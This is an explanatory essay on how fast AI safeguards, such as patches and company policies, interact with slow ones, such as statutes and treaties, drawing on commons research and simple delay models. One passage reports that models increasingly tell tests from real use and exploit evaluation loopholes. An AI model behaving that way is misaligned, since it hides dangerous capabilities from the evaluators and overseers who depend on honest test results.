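# How fast and slow safeguards for advanced AI work together

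## Safeguards that act in days and safeguards that take years

A safeguard on an AI system is any technical or institutional measure meant to prevent or limit harm from it. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for nerve-agent recipes, a company rule against releasing a model that fails certain tests, a statute that requires companies to report accidents, and a treaty between states. Some safeguards take much longer to put in place than others. An engineer can install a new filter in an afternoon, while a parliament may need three years to pass a statute, and by then the companies may have retired the systems that prompted it.

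A fast control is a safeguard that one organisation can adopt or change within days or weeks. A slow control usually takes years, mostly because many parties have to agree to it. A chief executive can change company policy after one meeting. A statute needs a majority in a legislature, often after long consultation, and a treaty needs signatures and then ratification in each state.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, control most of the fast safeguards on those models. Many of them publish a safety framework, which sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reports that 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Much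 of a typical framework consists of if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, the company will tighten its security, restrict access to the model and monitor its use in real time. Several developers acted on such commitments in 2025, adding stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

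Companies still largely set these rules themselves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence pointed out in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) for the United Nations that developers define their own risk thresholds, with no standard evaluation and no outside verification.

### Four steps from problem to safeguard

Response time is the time from the first sign of a problem to the moment a safeguard against it is in force. Milton Friedman's 1948 essay *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* divided the delay in economic policy into three lags: between the need for action and its recognition, between recognition and action, and between action and its effect. The response to a problem with AI can be divided in the same way, into noticing the problem, deciding on a safeguard and putting it into effect. Revision is a fourth step, because the first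 version of a safeguard is often wrong or becomes wrong when the technology changes.

| Safeguard | Noticing | Deciding | Putting into effect | Revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Hours to months | Hours to days | Hours to weeks | Days to weeks |
| Company policy | Days to months | Days to weeks | Days to weeks | Weeks |
| Statute | Months to years | Years | Months to years | Years |
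| Professional norm | Years | Years | Years | Years to decades |
| Treaty | Years | Years | Years | Years to decades |

These are rough orders of magnitude, not measurements, and individual cases fall outside them.

A model patch is a change to a deployed AI system that corrects its behaviour, such as a new filter, retraining or a return to an earlier version. A company that runs the model on its own servers can monitor how people use it and change it without anyone's permission. In 1999 the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that the architecture of a technology works as a form of regulation. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies this idea to AI. A patch is regulation in that sense because it can change the system for users by the next morning without a vote in a legislature. However, Bengio and colleagues note that repairs after deployment disrupt the operations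 that depend on a model, and that current repairs are only partly effective.

A company policy takes somewhat longer, since executives and sometimes a board have to approve it and staff have to learn it. Most of the delay with a statute comes from deciding on it, but the wait continues after it passes. The EU AI Act has been in force since 2024, yet *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) lists duties in it that begin to apply only in August 2028.

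Professional norms are harder to time because nobody enacts them. A norm is a shared expectation within an occupation about how to do the work properly, for instance that a developer should seek outside review before a risky release. Norms spread through training, hiring and example, and through written standards where an occupation has them. Written standards are easier to time because their development is dated. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN agency for telecommunications, the international standard on AI risk management took four to five years. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called that far too long. Treaties also require governments with different priorities and values to bargain, and a later amendment may reopen the whole agreement.

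The first column deserves more attention than it usually gets, because people can't act quickly on a problem they haven't noticed. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testing could miss a dangerous capability. The developer may then take as long as anyone else to notice it. Legislators have a further disadvantage, because developers disclose only part of what they know about their training data, problems during development and internal test results.

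Measuring response time also depends on what counts as a response. Liu, who writes about robots and other AI systems with bodies, counts a response only if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates funding or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. A similarly strict standard is useful for companies, whose response time should run until a filter works rather than until a blog post promises one. Liu adds that speed can mislead when an authority sees few of the cases, since it may respond quickly to those and still lag badly overall.

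Friedman also suspected that the economic measures a government can adopt soonest take the longest to work. A central bank can buy bonds at once, but the economy responds late. A public spending programme takes longer to start, but then creates jobs almost immediately. He called much of this analysis conjectural, and it does not apply to a filter, which works as soon as it is on. It may well apply to a company policy, which somebody can sign in a day but which depends on hundreds of people changing how they work.

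### Quick to adopt, easy to withdraw

A "fast" safeguard can mean one that people can adopt quickly or one that they can withdraw easily. Company pledges and most patches are both. An emergency law can be quick to pass but hard to repeal. The US Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened surveillance powers, less than seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and most of it is still law. Some treaties are the opposite. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took years to negotiate, but a state may leave it on three months' notice.

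David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who wrote mainly in the 1980s, had a measure for the second property called control cost, which is the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be mistaken. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe what he thought raised this cost: long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle. He argued that a society can tolerate mistakes if it discovers them soon and can correct them at little cost.

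This argument favours safeguards that are easy to undo, but with a large reservation. Collingridge was concerned with correcting mistaken decisions, whereas people also drop sound safeguards that have become inconvenient, and reversibility makes that easier too. Bengio and colleagues describe how a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. A company is therefore most likely to abandon a pledge when keeping it would lose it the most business, which is often when the pledge matters.

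Public measures have the opposite weakness. In a passage that the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) reproduces, Friedman wrote that inertia and politics hinder the "ready reversal" of policies that turn out to point in the wrong direction. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) describe a related problem in the United States, which they call "regulatory debt." It builds up when a government relies on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing laws suited to a new technology. The term parallels programmers' "technical debt," in which hasty code written to meet a deadline makes each new feature harder to add. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to rework the existing rules and create a new expert agency. Their opinion piece identifies a problem that is not visible when a measure is adopted, but it does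 not show that waiting for the better statute would have done less harm than the quick fix.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. The decision to publish may take a day, but it is permanent because nobody can recall the model afterwards. Users can also strip out its safeguards more easily. The developer can patch its own copy but not the downloaded ones, so the quickest of all safeguards is no longer available for those copies.

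### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Lan Xue, a dean at Tsinghua University quoted by ITU, said that "technology moves very fast, and the world of governance is moving much slower." According to the ITU report, AI safety research is also progressing more slowly than AI's capabilities, and technical standards take too long to write.

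Bengio and colleagues write that the capabilities of the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. The technology can change while lawmakers are still working, which makes it hard to write a rule that addresses a new risk and still fits several years later. Rules that rely on a technical quantity, such as the computing power used to train a model, are especially likely to become outdated.

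Other measurements also show rapid progress. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Adoption has also been quick. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, while the World Wide Web took about 15 years to bring the internet to a billion. AI may now be improving even faster. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI is doing more of the work.

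However, test scores are an imperfect guide to how soon a law goes out of date. How badly the pacing problem affects a law depends a good deal on what its drafters based its requirements on. A duty to report serious accidents makes as much sense after a model doubles its score as before, but a list of banned techniques may make less sense.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that when facts change faster than Congress or the agencies can react, courts applying broadly worded statutes or common-law doctrines will typically respond sooner. This is a fair correction to the view that all law is slow, but courts need a case, which usually means that somebody has already suffered harm.

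In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge observed that people can steer a technology most easily in its early stages, when they know too little about its harmful effects to justify steering it. By the time the effects are plain, firms, users and infrastructure have grown up around the technology, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling). This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Passing laws faster would solve the pacing problem but not this dilemma, because legislators would still not know, in the early years, what the laws should contain.

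Bengio and colleagues call the AI version an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures if they act early, but they may leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The United Nations (2026), in its announcement of the scientific panel's report, emphasized the danger of waiting, because clear evidence may arrive too late to use.

Collingridge still thought some control was possible. He advised keeping several technical options open, proceeding in small steps and preferring decisions that people can easily correct. Critics have since objected to dividing a technology's development so neatly into early and late stages. Genus and Stirling report that one critic, Kiran, sees a technology and its social uses as developing together, which leaves room to shape both in the middle of the process. Frontier AI partly fits this view, because each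 new model gives its developer another chance to change course, but the businesses and habits that formed around the previous model remain.

Fast controls suit the early stage, when little is known and corrections are likely, but the organisation that adopts them can usually abandon them just as fast. Slow controls can hold that organisation to its commitments, but they may arrive late or fit the problem badly. Both now apply to the same companies and often to the same models, so which kind is better matters less than when they support each other, when they conflict, and what both miss.

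## What research on shared resources says about rules that change at different speeds

Much of the research on how quick and slow rules work together concerns fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Economists call these common-pool resources, because many people can draw on them and whatever one person takes is gone for the rest. Each user gains by taking a little more, but the resource may collapse if everyone does. The ecologist Garrett Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons in 1968 and argued that only private ownership or central government could prevent it. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, replied that many communities had prevented it with rules they made themselves. Such communities sometimes failed, as did private owners and governments.

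### Quick and slow rules in the Maine lobster fishery

One of their cases is the lobster fishery off the US state of Maine, where fishers have a lot of influence over both the informal rules and the law. The rules that can change fastest are informal. The anthropologist James Acheson, who studied the fishery for decades, found that fishers from each harbour treat the nearby waters as their own. If an outsider sets traps there, somebody may tie a knot around the buoy as a warning and later cut the traps loose. Cutting gear is illegal, but a harbour's fishers can decide to do it overnight.

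State law changes much more slowly. Since 1933 Maine has banned landing lobsters above a maximum size as well as those below a minimum, which protects both the young and the largest breeders. Another rule combines a quick action by fishers with a slow-changing law. When fishers catch a female carrying eggs, they cut a small notch in her tail and put her back, and the law forbids anyone who catches her later from keeping her. Cutting the notch takes a few seconds, and for a long time it was voluntary. Because of the statute, the notch protects the lobster along the whole coast, even from fishers who don't know the person who cut it.

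A 1995 law connected local and state rules more formally. It divided the coast into zones, each with an elected council of licensed fishers. A council can propose a limit on the number of traps, and the state can adopt it if two-thirds of those voting in the zone agree. The legislature set the procedure and left the trap limits, which are more likely to need changing, to a local vote.

According to Dietz and colleagues, fishers find the lobster rules credible and compliance is very high. Authorities imposed the rules for cod and related fish in Maine's inshore waters, using models that fishers did not believe, and compliance was relatively low. The lobster rules appear to have saved that fishery from destruction, though they probably did not cause the steep rise in catches after 1986. Comparing two fisheries can't establish how much the rules contributed, because the species also differ.

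Fishers can also use their influence to block a rule. In 2023 a survey found a sharp fall in young lobsters, which required an increase in the minimum catch size under a plan adopted earlier that year. Maine's fishers objected, and in 2025 the interstate commission responsible for the stock dropped the increase.

### Conditions for adaptive governance

Adaptive governance means arranging institutions so that people revise the rules as evidence comes in. Dietz and colleagues argue that any fixed set of rules eventually stops working, because the economy and technology change and people find ways around the rules. Fixed rules also rely too heavily on current knowledge, some of which is likely to be wrong.

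Five conditions make people more likely to manage a shared resource successfully, though few places meet all five. First, monitoring is cheap and its results are easy to verify. Second, the resource, its users and their technology change at a moderate pace. Third, users meet often and know each other, which builds trust and makes cheating easier to notice. Fourth, keeping outsiders away costs little. Fifth, the users themselves support enforcement.

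Monitoring can fail even when a government invests in it, as it did with the northern cod off eastern Canada. After a near-collapse, Canada took exclusive control of the fishery out to 200 miles in 1977, and during the 1980s its scientists believed the stock was recovering. The government set generous catch limits and subsidised new boats. However, the scientists had treated several populations as one and relied on catch data from offshore vessels. Inshore fishers were catching smaller and smaller fish and doubted the estimates, but the scientists left their evidence out of the assessments. The stock collapsed, and the government stopped all fishing for it. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake by relying on developers' summary reports and never asking the customers and outside testers who may notice trouble first.

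For regional and global problems, Dietz and colleagues recommend structured discussion among scientists, users and the public. In 1994, for example, such talks in the United States produced an interim rule on by-products of water disinfection and an agreement to collect more data and reconsider the rule. Dietz and colleagues also recommend several layers of overlapping institutions and a mix of rule types. Someone who gets around one kind of rule may still be constrained by another, so the overlap can be useful even if it looks wasteful.

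The evidence for these principles is strongest for small, local resources, where researchers have documented hundreds of lasting successes and many failures. The principles are less well tested on a larger scale. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 halted the rise of ozone-depleting chemicals worldwide, but by 2003 efforts on greenhouse gases had achieved nothing comparable. Local arrangements that had sustained resources for centuries often failed when conditions changed rapidly, which is a reason for caution in applying this evidence to AI.

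### Many centres of decision

In polycentric governance, several decision-making bodies are formally independent but take account of each other. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced the idea in 1961 to describe metropolitan areas, where critics saw the many overlapping local authorities as chaos. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues later compared police departments that served similar neighbourhoods. Ostrom recounts in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010) that they never found a large department that outperformed smaller ones in direct services to citizens. But metropolitan areas with only a few crime laboratories and radio services were more efficient. By analogy, each AI developer might monitor its own users while all developers share a few laboratories that test models for dangerous biological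 knowledge.

Ostrom applied the idea to climate change. She thought a global treaty was necessary, but that doing nothing while waiting for one would maximise the risk, since cities, states and firms could act sooner and learn from each other's attempts. Larger bodies would deal with problems that small ones handle badly, such as local tyrants and people who don't contribute, and would pay for major research. She expected people to accept short-term sacrifices when they understand the problem, know who else is involved and trust that most others are complying.

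Her argument also relies on local benefits. A family that insulates its house reduces emissions for everyone and lowers its own heating bill. Some AI safeguards similarly benefit the company that adopts them, because a company whose model deletes customers' files will lose customers. A company gains much less from preventing a rare catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. By this reasoning, companies are more likely to act voluntarily against everyday failures than against the worst ones.

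Ostrom took seriously five problems that critics had raised with scattered climate efforts. Restrictions in one place can push an activity to another with weaker rules, which she calls leakage. Inconsistent policies make it harder to sell one technology everywhere, and some parties free ride on the efforts of others. The other two problems, inadequate certification and gaming, have both appeared in the market for carbon credits. One study of 93 randomly chosen projects found that in most cases the consultants who approved them lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each. Another found that almost 30% of credits came from destroying a single waste gas from refrigerant production. Manufacturers could earn almost twice as much from those credits as from the refrigerant, and some appear to have made the gas mainly to be paid for destroying it. AI auditing could fail in the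 same ways if auditors are unqualified or developers tune a model to pass a known test.

The police research is field evidence, but Ostrom's expectation that local climate efforts would add up was partly a forecast. Since she wrote, European emissions have fallen, while global emissions have reached record highs.

### Scales, levels and the gaps between them

*Scale and Cross-Scale Dynamics* (2006), by David Cash and seven colleagues, examines how contact between different decision-making bodies breaks down. It defines a scale as a dimension used to measure something, and a level as a position on that scale. For example, a day and a decade are levels on the scale of time, and a city and a nation are levels on the scale of jurisdiction. A company policy and a treaty therefore sit at different levels on both scales. The paper is about the environment, but the three failures it describes all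 have plausible counterparts in AI.

Researchers who study shared resources call one failure ignorance, meaning people overlook how events at one level affect another. A regulator might treat a hiring tool as a small product used by one employer and miss that hundreds of employers use tools that are built on the same model and share its flaw.

In a mismatch, people know about the connection, but the responsible institution is at the wrong level. For example, a national authority can order a company to withdraw a model, but it has no power over copies that people have downloaded abroad. A mismatch is temporal when the responsible institution works at the wrong speed for the problem. A new kind of AI-assisted fraud may spread in a week, while the agency in charge needs a year to issue a rule.

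Plurality is the failure to recognize that people see and value scales differently. A security official may care most about the model due next month, while a teachers' union thinks about the next ten years of schooling. There may be no single best level for addressing both concerns, and a rule made for one group may seem to the other to address the wrong problem.

Cash and colleagues also describe three responses, including institutional interplay and co-management. Institutional interplay is how one set of rules affects another. It can be helpful, as when a statute requires a company to follow its own safety policy, or harmful, as when a national law displaces a state law that was working. In co-management, government and users share authority, as in Maine's lobster zones. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to this, because independent experts drafted it with contributions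 from developers, academics and civil society, and companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act.

A boundary organisation works between groups that need each other's knowledge, such as scientists and officials, and answers to both. The UK's AI Security Institute plays part of this role. Its researchers test models for the government, sometimes before release, and explain the results to officials. However, it depends on developers' cooperation for much of its access, which may make it hard for the institute to criticise them severely.

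These categories are useful for finding where a system of safeguards has a gap. They do not show how often each response succeeds.

### Revolt, remember and pace layers

*Panarchy* (2002), by the ecologists Lance Gunderson and C. S. Holling, describes ecosystems and societies as sets of linked cycles. Each cycle goes through growth, then a long period of increasing rigidity, then collapse and reorganisation. Smaller cycles run faster than larger ones. Two of the links between small and large cycles are relevant to fast and slow safeguards.

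"Revolt" occurs when a small, fast change upsets a larger, slower structure. A spark that would normally burn a patch of undergrowth can destroy a whole forest made vulnerable by old, dense growth. Something similar happened during the drafting of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its intended use. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which has no single intended use, and legislators added obligations for general-purpose models late in the negotiations.

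"Remember" is the link in the other direction, through which the slow structure shapes recovery after a collapse. For example, seeds in the soil and surviving trees influence what grows back after a fire. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the main US executive order on AI safety, but the risk guidance of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) remained available. That June, Texas passed an AI law that lets a company cite NIST's guidance as part of its defence. This link can also restore a bad arrangement, because officials who rebuild after a failure may return to the procedures they already know.

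Stewart Brand, a writer and co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, proposed a similar picture in the late 1990s. The *Pace Layers framework* divides civilisation into six layers, from fastest to slowest: fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. The fast layers experiment and respond to shocks, while the slow ones preserve what has been learned and stabilise the whole. Company safety policies would belong to commerce and statutes to governance, whose "job is to be slow." Good practices could begin in companies and pass into law, but commerce is too short-sighted to be given control of governance.

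Brand also warns that sudden changes in the slow layers are probably a mistake. Gunderson and Holling put more emphasis on collapse, and argue that a slow structure may be fragile because it has resisted change for so long. A legislator who followed Brand would favour leaving an old statute in place, but Gunderson and Holling's account gives a reason to check whether the statute could survive the next surprise.

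Neither panarchy nor pace layers is evidence about AI policy. Ecologists derived the panarchy cycles partly from field studies of forests, but applying them to laws is a matter of interpretation. Pace layers are a metaphor. At a talk recorded in The Interval's *Pace Layers Thinking*, Brand joked that his diagram was "a data free document." The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling, who used the idea in an essay on design, conceded that nobody can falsify or quantify it.

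### How far AI resembles a fishery

The five conditions that Dietz and colleagues list allow a rough comparison. The entries below are judgements, not measurements.

| Condition | Maine lobster | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, reliable monitoring | Largely met: buoys identify the owner and a warden can measure the catch | Poorly met: outsiders see little, and models may behave differently in tests |
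| Moderate pace of change | Met for much of its history | Not met: capabilities improve from month to month |
| Frequent contact and trust | Met within a harbour | Partly met: few companies, but they are rivals and some are in rival states |
| Outsiders easy to exclude | Largely met: licences and harbour territories | Partly met: training is expensive, but anyone can run a downloaded model |
| Users support enforcement | Mostly met | Mixed: many publish safety frameworks but set their own thresholds |

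Fishers and AI developers both lobby over the rules that govern them. Dietz and colleagues note that powerful users can ignore the rules or reshape them in their own interest. An important difference between them is who bears the loss. Maine's fishers lose their living if the lobsters disappear, which gives them a reason to support strict rules. A developer whose model helps somebody attack a water supply may face lawsuits and lose business, but most of the damage falls on people who had no part in the developer's decisions.

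The small number of frontier developers helps regulators, who can know each one by name. Dietz and colleagues list the number of regulated parties among the factors that separated successful emissions trading programmes from less successful ones. But one developer that abandons its safeguards can undo much of the restraint of the others, whereas a cheat in a fishery of thousands takes only a small share of the catch. Research on shared resources also favours mild penalties for a first offence and harsher ones for repeat offenders. A mild fine may teach a lobster fisher to follow the rules, but a company that spends billions on a model may treat it as a business cost.

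Some researchers want to carry Ostrom's principles into the companies themselves. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, treats rules such as graduated penalties as ways to change the rewards facing both employees and AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals with some independence. He uses the Price equation from evolutionary theory, which in its simplest form for organisations is:

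Change in average performance = selection between groups + average selection within groups

Each term on the right measures how closely performance is related to success, meaning growing or being copied. Competition within a group may reward selfish behaviour, while competition between groups often rewards cooperation, and the rules influence which effect is stronger. If the groups are companies, though, market competition rewards cooperation inside each company. It rewards restraint towards the public only if customers, courts or regulators make the company's success depend on it. Harré offers a theoretical model illustrated with cases, which can suggest rules to try but is not field evidence that they work on AI.

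Learning by trial and error is the hardest part of the comparison to defend. Fisheries also suffer lasting damage, and the northern cod has not returned to its former abundance. But when one fishery fails, others remain intact, and researchers could learn from hundreds of separate cases. Dietz and colleagues wrote of failed local schemes that "at least these tragedies are local." An error in a widely used AI model can reach every user at once. Adaptive governance depends on people surviving and noticing errors, which may not be possible with the worst AI errors.

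### Acting before the harm is clear

Researchers who treat AI as a complex adaptive system accept much of this objection. The many parts of such a system interact and adjust to each other, so small changes can have large effects that nobody can predict by studying the parts alone. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out that one flaw in an underlying model can spread to every product built on it, and that failures can pass into connected systems such as power or water supply.

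Kolt and colleagues conclude that governments need to act early and on a large scale, as well as adapt. They draw an analogy with a pandemic, in which closing borders does most good at the start, when officials know least. The case for strong intervention can therefore weaken as evidence accumulates, because by then the measure no longer works. They also argue that human checks may be too slow for widely used systems, so automated oversight may become necessary despite its risks. They want regulators to set thresholds for intervention that take account of rare, very large losses. They observe that most current frameworks permit revision but do not specify what information should prompt it.

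Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, adds that companies adapt while governments learn. If a law places heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, a company may split or relabel a product to avoid that classification, and compliance can rise while the harm moves somewhere less visible. Paz wants regulators to treat each rule as an intervention, testing it in simulations before people are exposed to it and monitoring its effects. He bases this working paper on the general properties of complex systems, but the refrigerant manufacturers in Ostrom's article show that firms sometimes do respond to rules this way.

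This reply is based on other fields rather than on findings about AI. Epidemiologists could use earlier outbreaks to estimate how fast a new virus spreads, while AI regulators have few comparable cases and may intervene early against the wrong thing. Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct partly addresses this problem. A government that wrongly delays the release of a model's weights does real harm, but it can allow the release later, whereas a release is permanent.

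## Simple models of regulatory delay

A safeguard can arrive late and still be useful if the problem has not grown too much in the meantime. Several researchers have modeled this relationship with equations. Their models are far simpler than any real legislature or company, but they make the assumptions behind claims about delay easier to see.

### When changes arrive faster than responses

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how AI could contribute to a global catastrophe, express the problem as an inequality:

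interval between changes < time needed to respond

The left side is the typical time between consequential changes to deployed AI systems. The right side is the time people need to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. Suppose a company connects its model to new tools every two months, and its safety team needs three months to test each set. The second set goes live before the team finishes testing the first, and the backlog grows with every release.

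The inequality does not show that safeguards will fail. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a company can postpone deployment until the response is ready, and that existing restrictions may already cover the change. For example, a model that can only read a database can't directly alter the records, however capable it becomes. Other restrictions become less effective as models change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that thresholds based on training compute may miss models that improve by using more computing power when they answer.

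The size of each change and the initial safety margin also matter. Capabilities may grow faster than controls for some time while the controls remain adequate. If the controls were inadequate to begin with, they must improve faster than capabilities grow to become adequate.

A measure of AI research ability gives an idea of how much can change during one delay. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how efficiently AI models design experiments on eight AI research tasks. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing time the model and the best human expert needed to reach the same score. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend holds for 20 months, the growth is

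2^(20/3) ≈ 102

or about a hundredfold. Twenty months is also roughly the time between the release of ChatGPT and the EU AI Act's entry into force.

It is far from certain that the trend will last twenty months, which is about twice as long as the period in which Jaffe and Sherburn observed it. Their 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, which implies between 16-fold and about 3,500-fold growth over twenty months. Progress may also slow if further gains require new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' solutions and found none with a newly invented component.

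The choice of measure matters as much as the trend. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of the computing time they used, doubled only every 14.6 months, or grew by a factor of 2.6 over 20 months. An official worried about how little computing time AI needs to do research would look at the figure that accounts for computing time, and one worried about what AI can achieve at all would look at the figure for final quality, though neither measures danger directly.

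### The Socio-Institutional Asynchrony Model

A government that wants to reduce delay can pass a law sooner or put it into effect faster. Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, compares the two with a pair of S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1. One curve, S, represents the spread of the technology, and the other, I, the extent to which institutions cover it:

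S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.386(t − 1)))

I(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−n(t − m))), where n = 2 ln 9 / D and m = L + D/2

Time t is measured in years from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. L is the time until the law enters into force, D is the length of the rollout from 10% to 90% coverage, and m is the midpoint, when coverage reaches 50%. The growth rate of 1.386 per year comes from Kim's figure that the computing power used to train AI doubles every six months.

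The "social burden" is the area between the curves while the technology is ahead. A burden of one year equals a year in which everyone uses the technology and no rules cover it. Kim sets L at 1.67 years and D at 2 years to match the EU AI Act, although the European Commission proposed the Act before ChatGPT existed. Kim reports the percentages below, and the burdens in years follow from the formulas.

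| Scenario | L | D | Midpoint | Burden | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.67 | 2 | 2.67 | 1.51 | |
| Law a year earlier | 0.67 | 2 | 1.67 | 0.54 | 64.2% |
| Rollout a year shorter | 1.67 | 1 | 2.17 | 1.05 | 30.3% |

Kim concludes that governments should put more weight on starting early than on efficient administration. However, this ranking follows partly from how the model is built. When one S-shaped curve stays ahead of another, the area between them equals the distance between their midpoints. The institutional midpoint is L (the time until the law enters into force) plus half of D (the length of the rollout), so cutting a year from L moves the midpoint forward by a year, while cutting a year from D moves it forward by six months. Any model with a symmetrical rollout curve that begins when the law enters into force will produce this ratio of about two to one, regardless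 of the facts about AI.

An early start has some further advantage in the formulas. Making the rollout instant would also move the midpoint by a full year, but it would cut the burden by only about half. This is because coverage would jump from nothing to complete, and coverage beyond what the technology yet requires does not reduce the burden in the model.

A more serious weakness is that the model counts all coverage as equally good. A hasty law aimed at the wrong risk closes the gap as well as a careful one, so the model leaves out the Collingridge dilemma, in which legislators who act early don't yet know what to write. Kim recommends starting with guidelines or other non-binding rules instead of waiting for a flawless law. That may be sensible, but the model can't be used to test it because it doesn't distinguish non-binding rules from binding ones.

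The model's technology curve also levels off after a few years, so the institutions always catch up. Kim says the percentages illustrate structural trends and are not precise predictions. They depend heavily on the inputs. Setting the rollout to four years, to match the latest dates Liu lists, raises the burden from about 1.5 years to 2.5.

### A feedback illustration

Kim treats a law as a single event, but companies and regulators usually adjust their rules repeatedly in response to what they observe. A standard equation from the study of feedback can illustrate how delay affects this process, though nobody has fitted it to data on AI regulation.

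Let x be the gap between the safeguards that people need and those they have. A positive x means that the rules are too weak, and a negative x that they are too strict. The gap changes according to

x′(t) = v − k x(t − d)

Here v is how fast growing capabilities increase the need for safeguards. The strength of correction, k, is the rate at which rule-makers reduce the gap they observe. The delay is d, so today's correction depends on the gap at a time d earlier.

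If the gap is steady, x′ is zero and x equals v/k. Stronger correction therefore makes the gap smaller, but the delay limits how strong the correction can safely be. To find the limit, let u be the difference between the gap and its steady value. Then

u′(t) = −k u(t − d)

Trying a solution of the form u = e^(λt) gives λ = −k e^(−λd). Multiplying both sides by d and writing z for λd turns this into

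z e^z = −kd

For real z, the left side has a minimum of −1/e at z = −1, so a real solution exists only if kd is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. Below that limit the gap can settle smoothly at v/k, but above it the correction overshoots and the gap oscillates around v/k.

The swings keep a constant size when λ is purely imaginary. Substituting λ = iω gives cos(ωd) = 0 and ω = k sin(ωd), and the first solution is kd = π/2, or about 1.57. The swings fade when kd is below this value and grow when it is above. *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions* (Wang, 2014) derives both thresholds with elementary mathematics, and *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) gives the same ranges.

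Lawmakers might overshoot if they tighten the rules on AI loan screening in response to complaints that are 20 months old. Lenders may have fixed most of the problem by then, but lawmakers would keep making the rules stricter as old complaints kept arriving. Lenders' objections would also be out of date by the time they reached lawmakers, who would then relax the rules too far.

The strongest correction without overshoot is k = 1/(e·d). Putting this into v/k gives the smallest steady gap without overshoot:

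e·v·d ≈ 2.72 × v × d

The safeguards then lag behind the need by about 2.7 times the delay. The table compares a company that can respond in a week with a legislature that takes 1.67 years, which is Kim's figure for the EU.

| | Delay of one week | Delay of 1.67 years |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest correction without overshoot (k) | 0.37 per week | 0.22 per year |
| Smallest steady gap without overshoot | 19 days of capability growth | 4.5 years of capability growth |
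| Swings grow if k exceeds | 1.57 per week | 0.94 per year |

The legislature's gap is 87 times as large as the company's, because the gap is proportional to the delay. Correcting at a higher rate would not help much, because above 0.94 per year the legislature's own corrections would produce larger and larger errors.

A constant v is a generous assumption. If the need for safeguards grew exponentially at rate g, the gap would too, and correction would leave this fraction of it:

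g / (g + k e^(−gd))

Assuming a doubling every three months, as in TasteVal, and the values of k in the table, a one-week control removes about 87% of the gap that would otherwise exist. The legislature removes less than 0.1%, because it responds to a gap about a hundredth of the present size. Nobody knows whether the need for safeguards grows at a rate similar to that of research efficiency, so these percentages only show how sensitive slow correction is to exponential growth.

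The gap depends on v multiplied by d, so a long delay is tolerable when v is small. This supports using quick controls for rapid changes and slow ones for lasting trends. A new way to trick a model into writing malware may spread within days, so a filter is a better first response than legislation. The question of who compensates a person injured by an AI system changes much more slowly.

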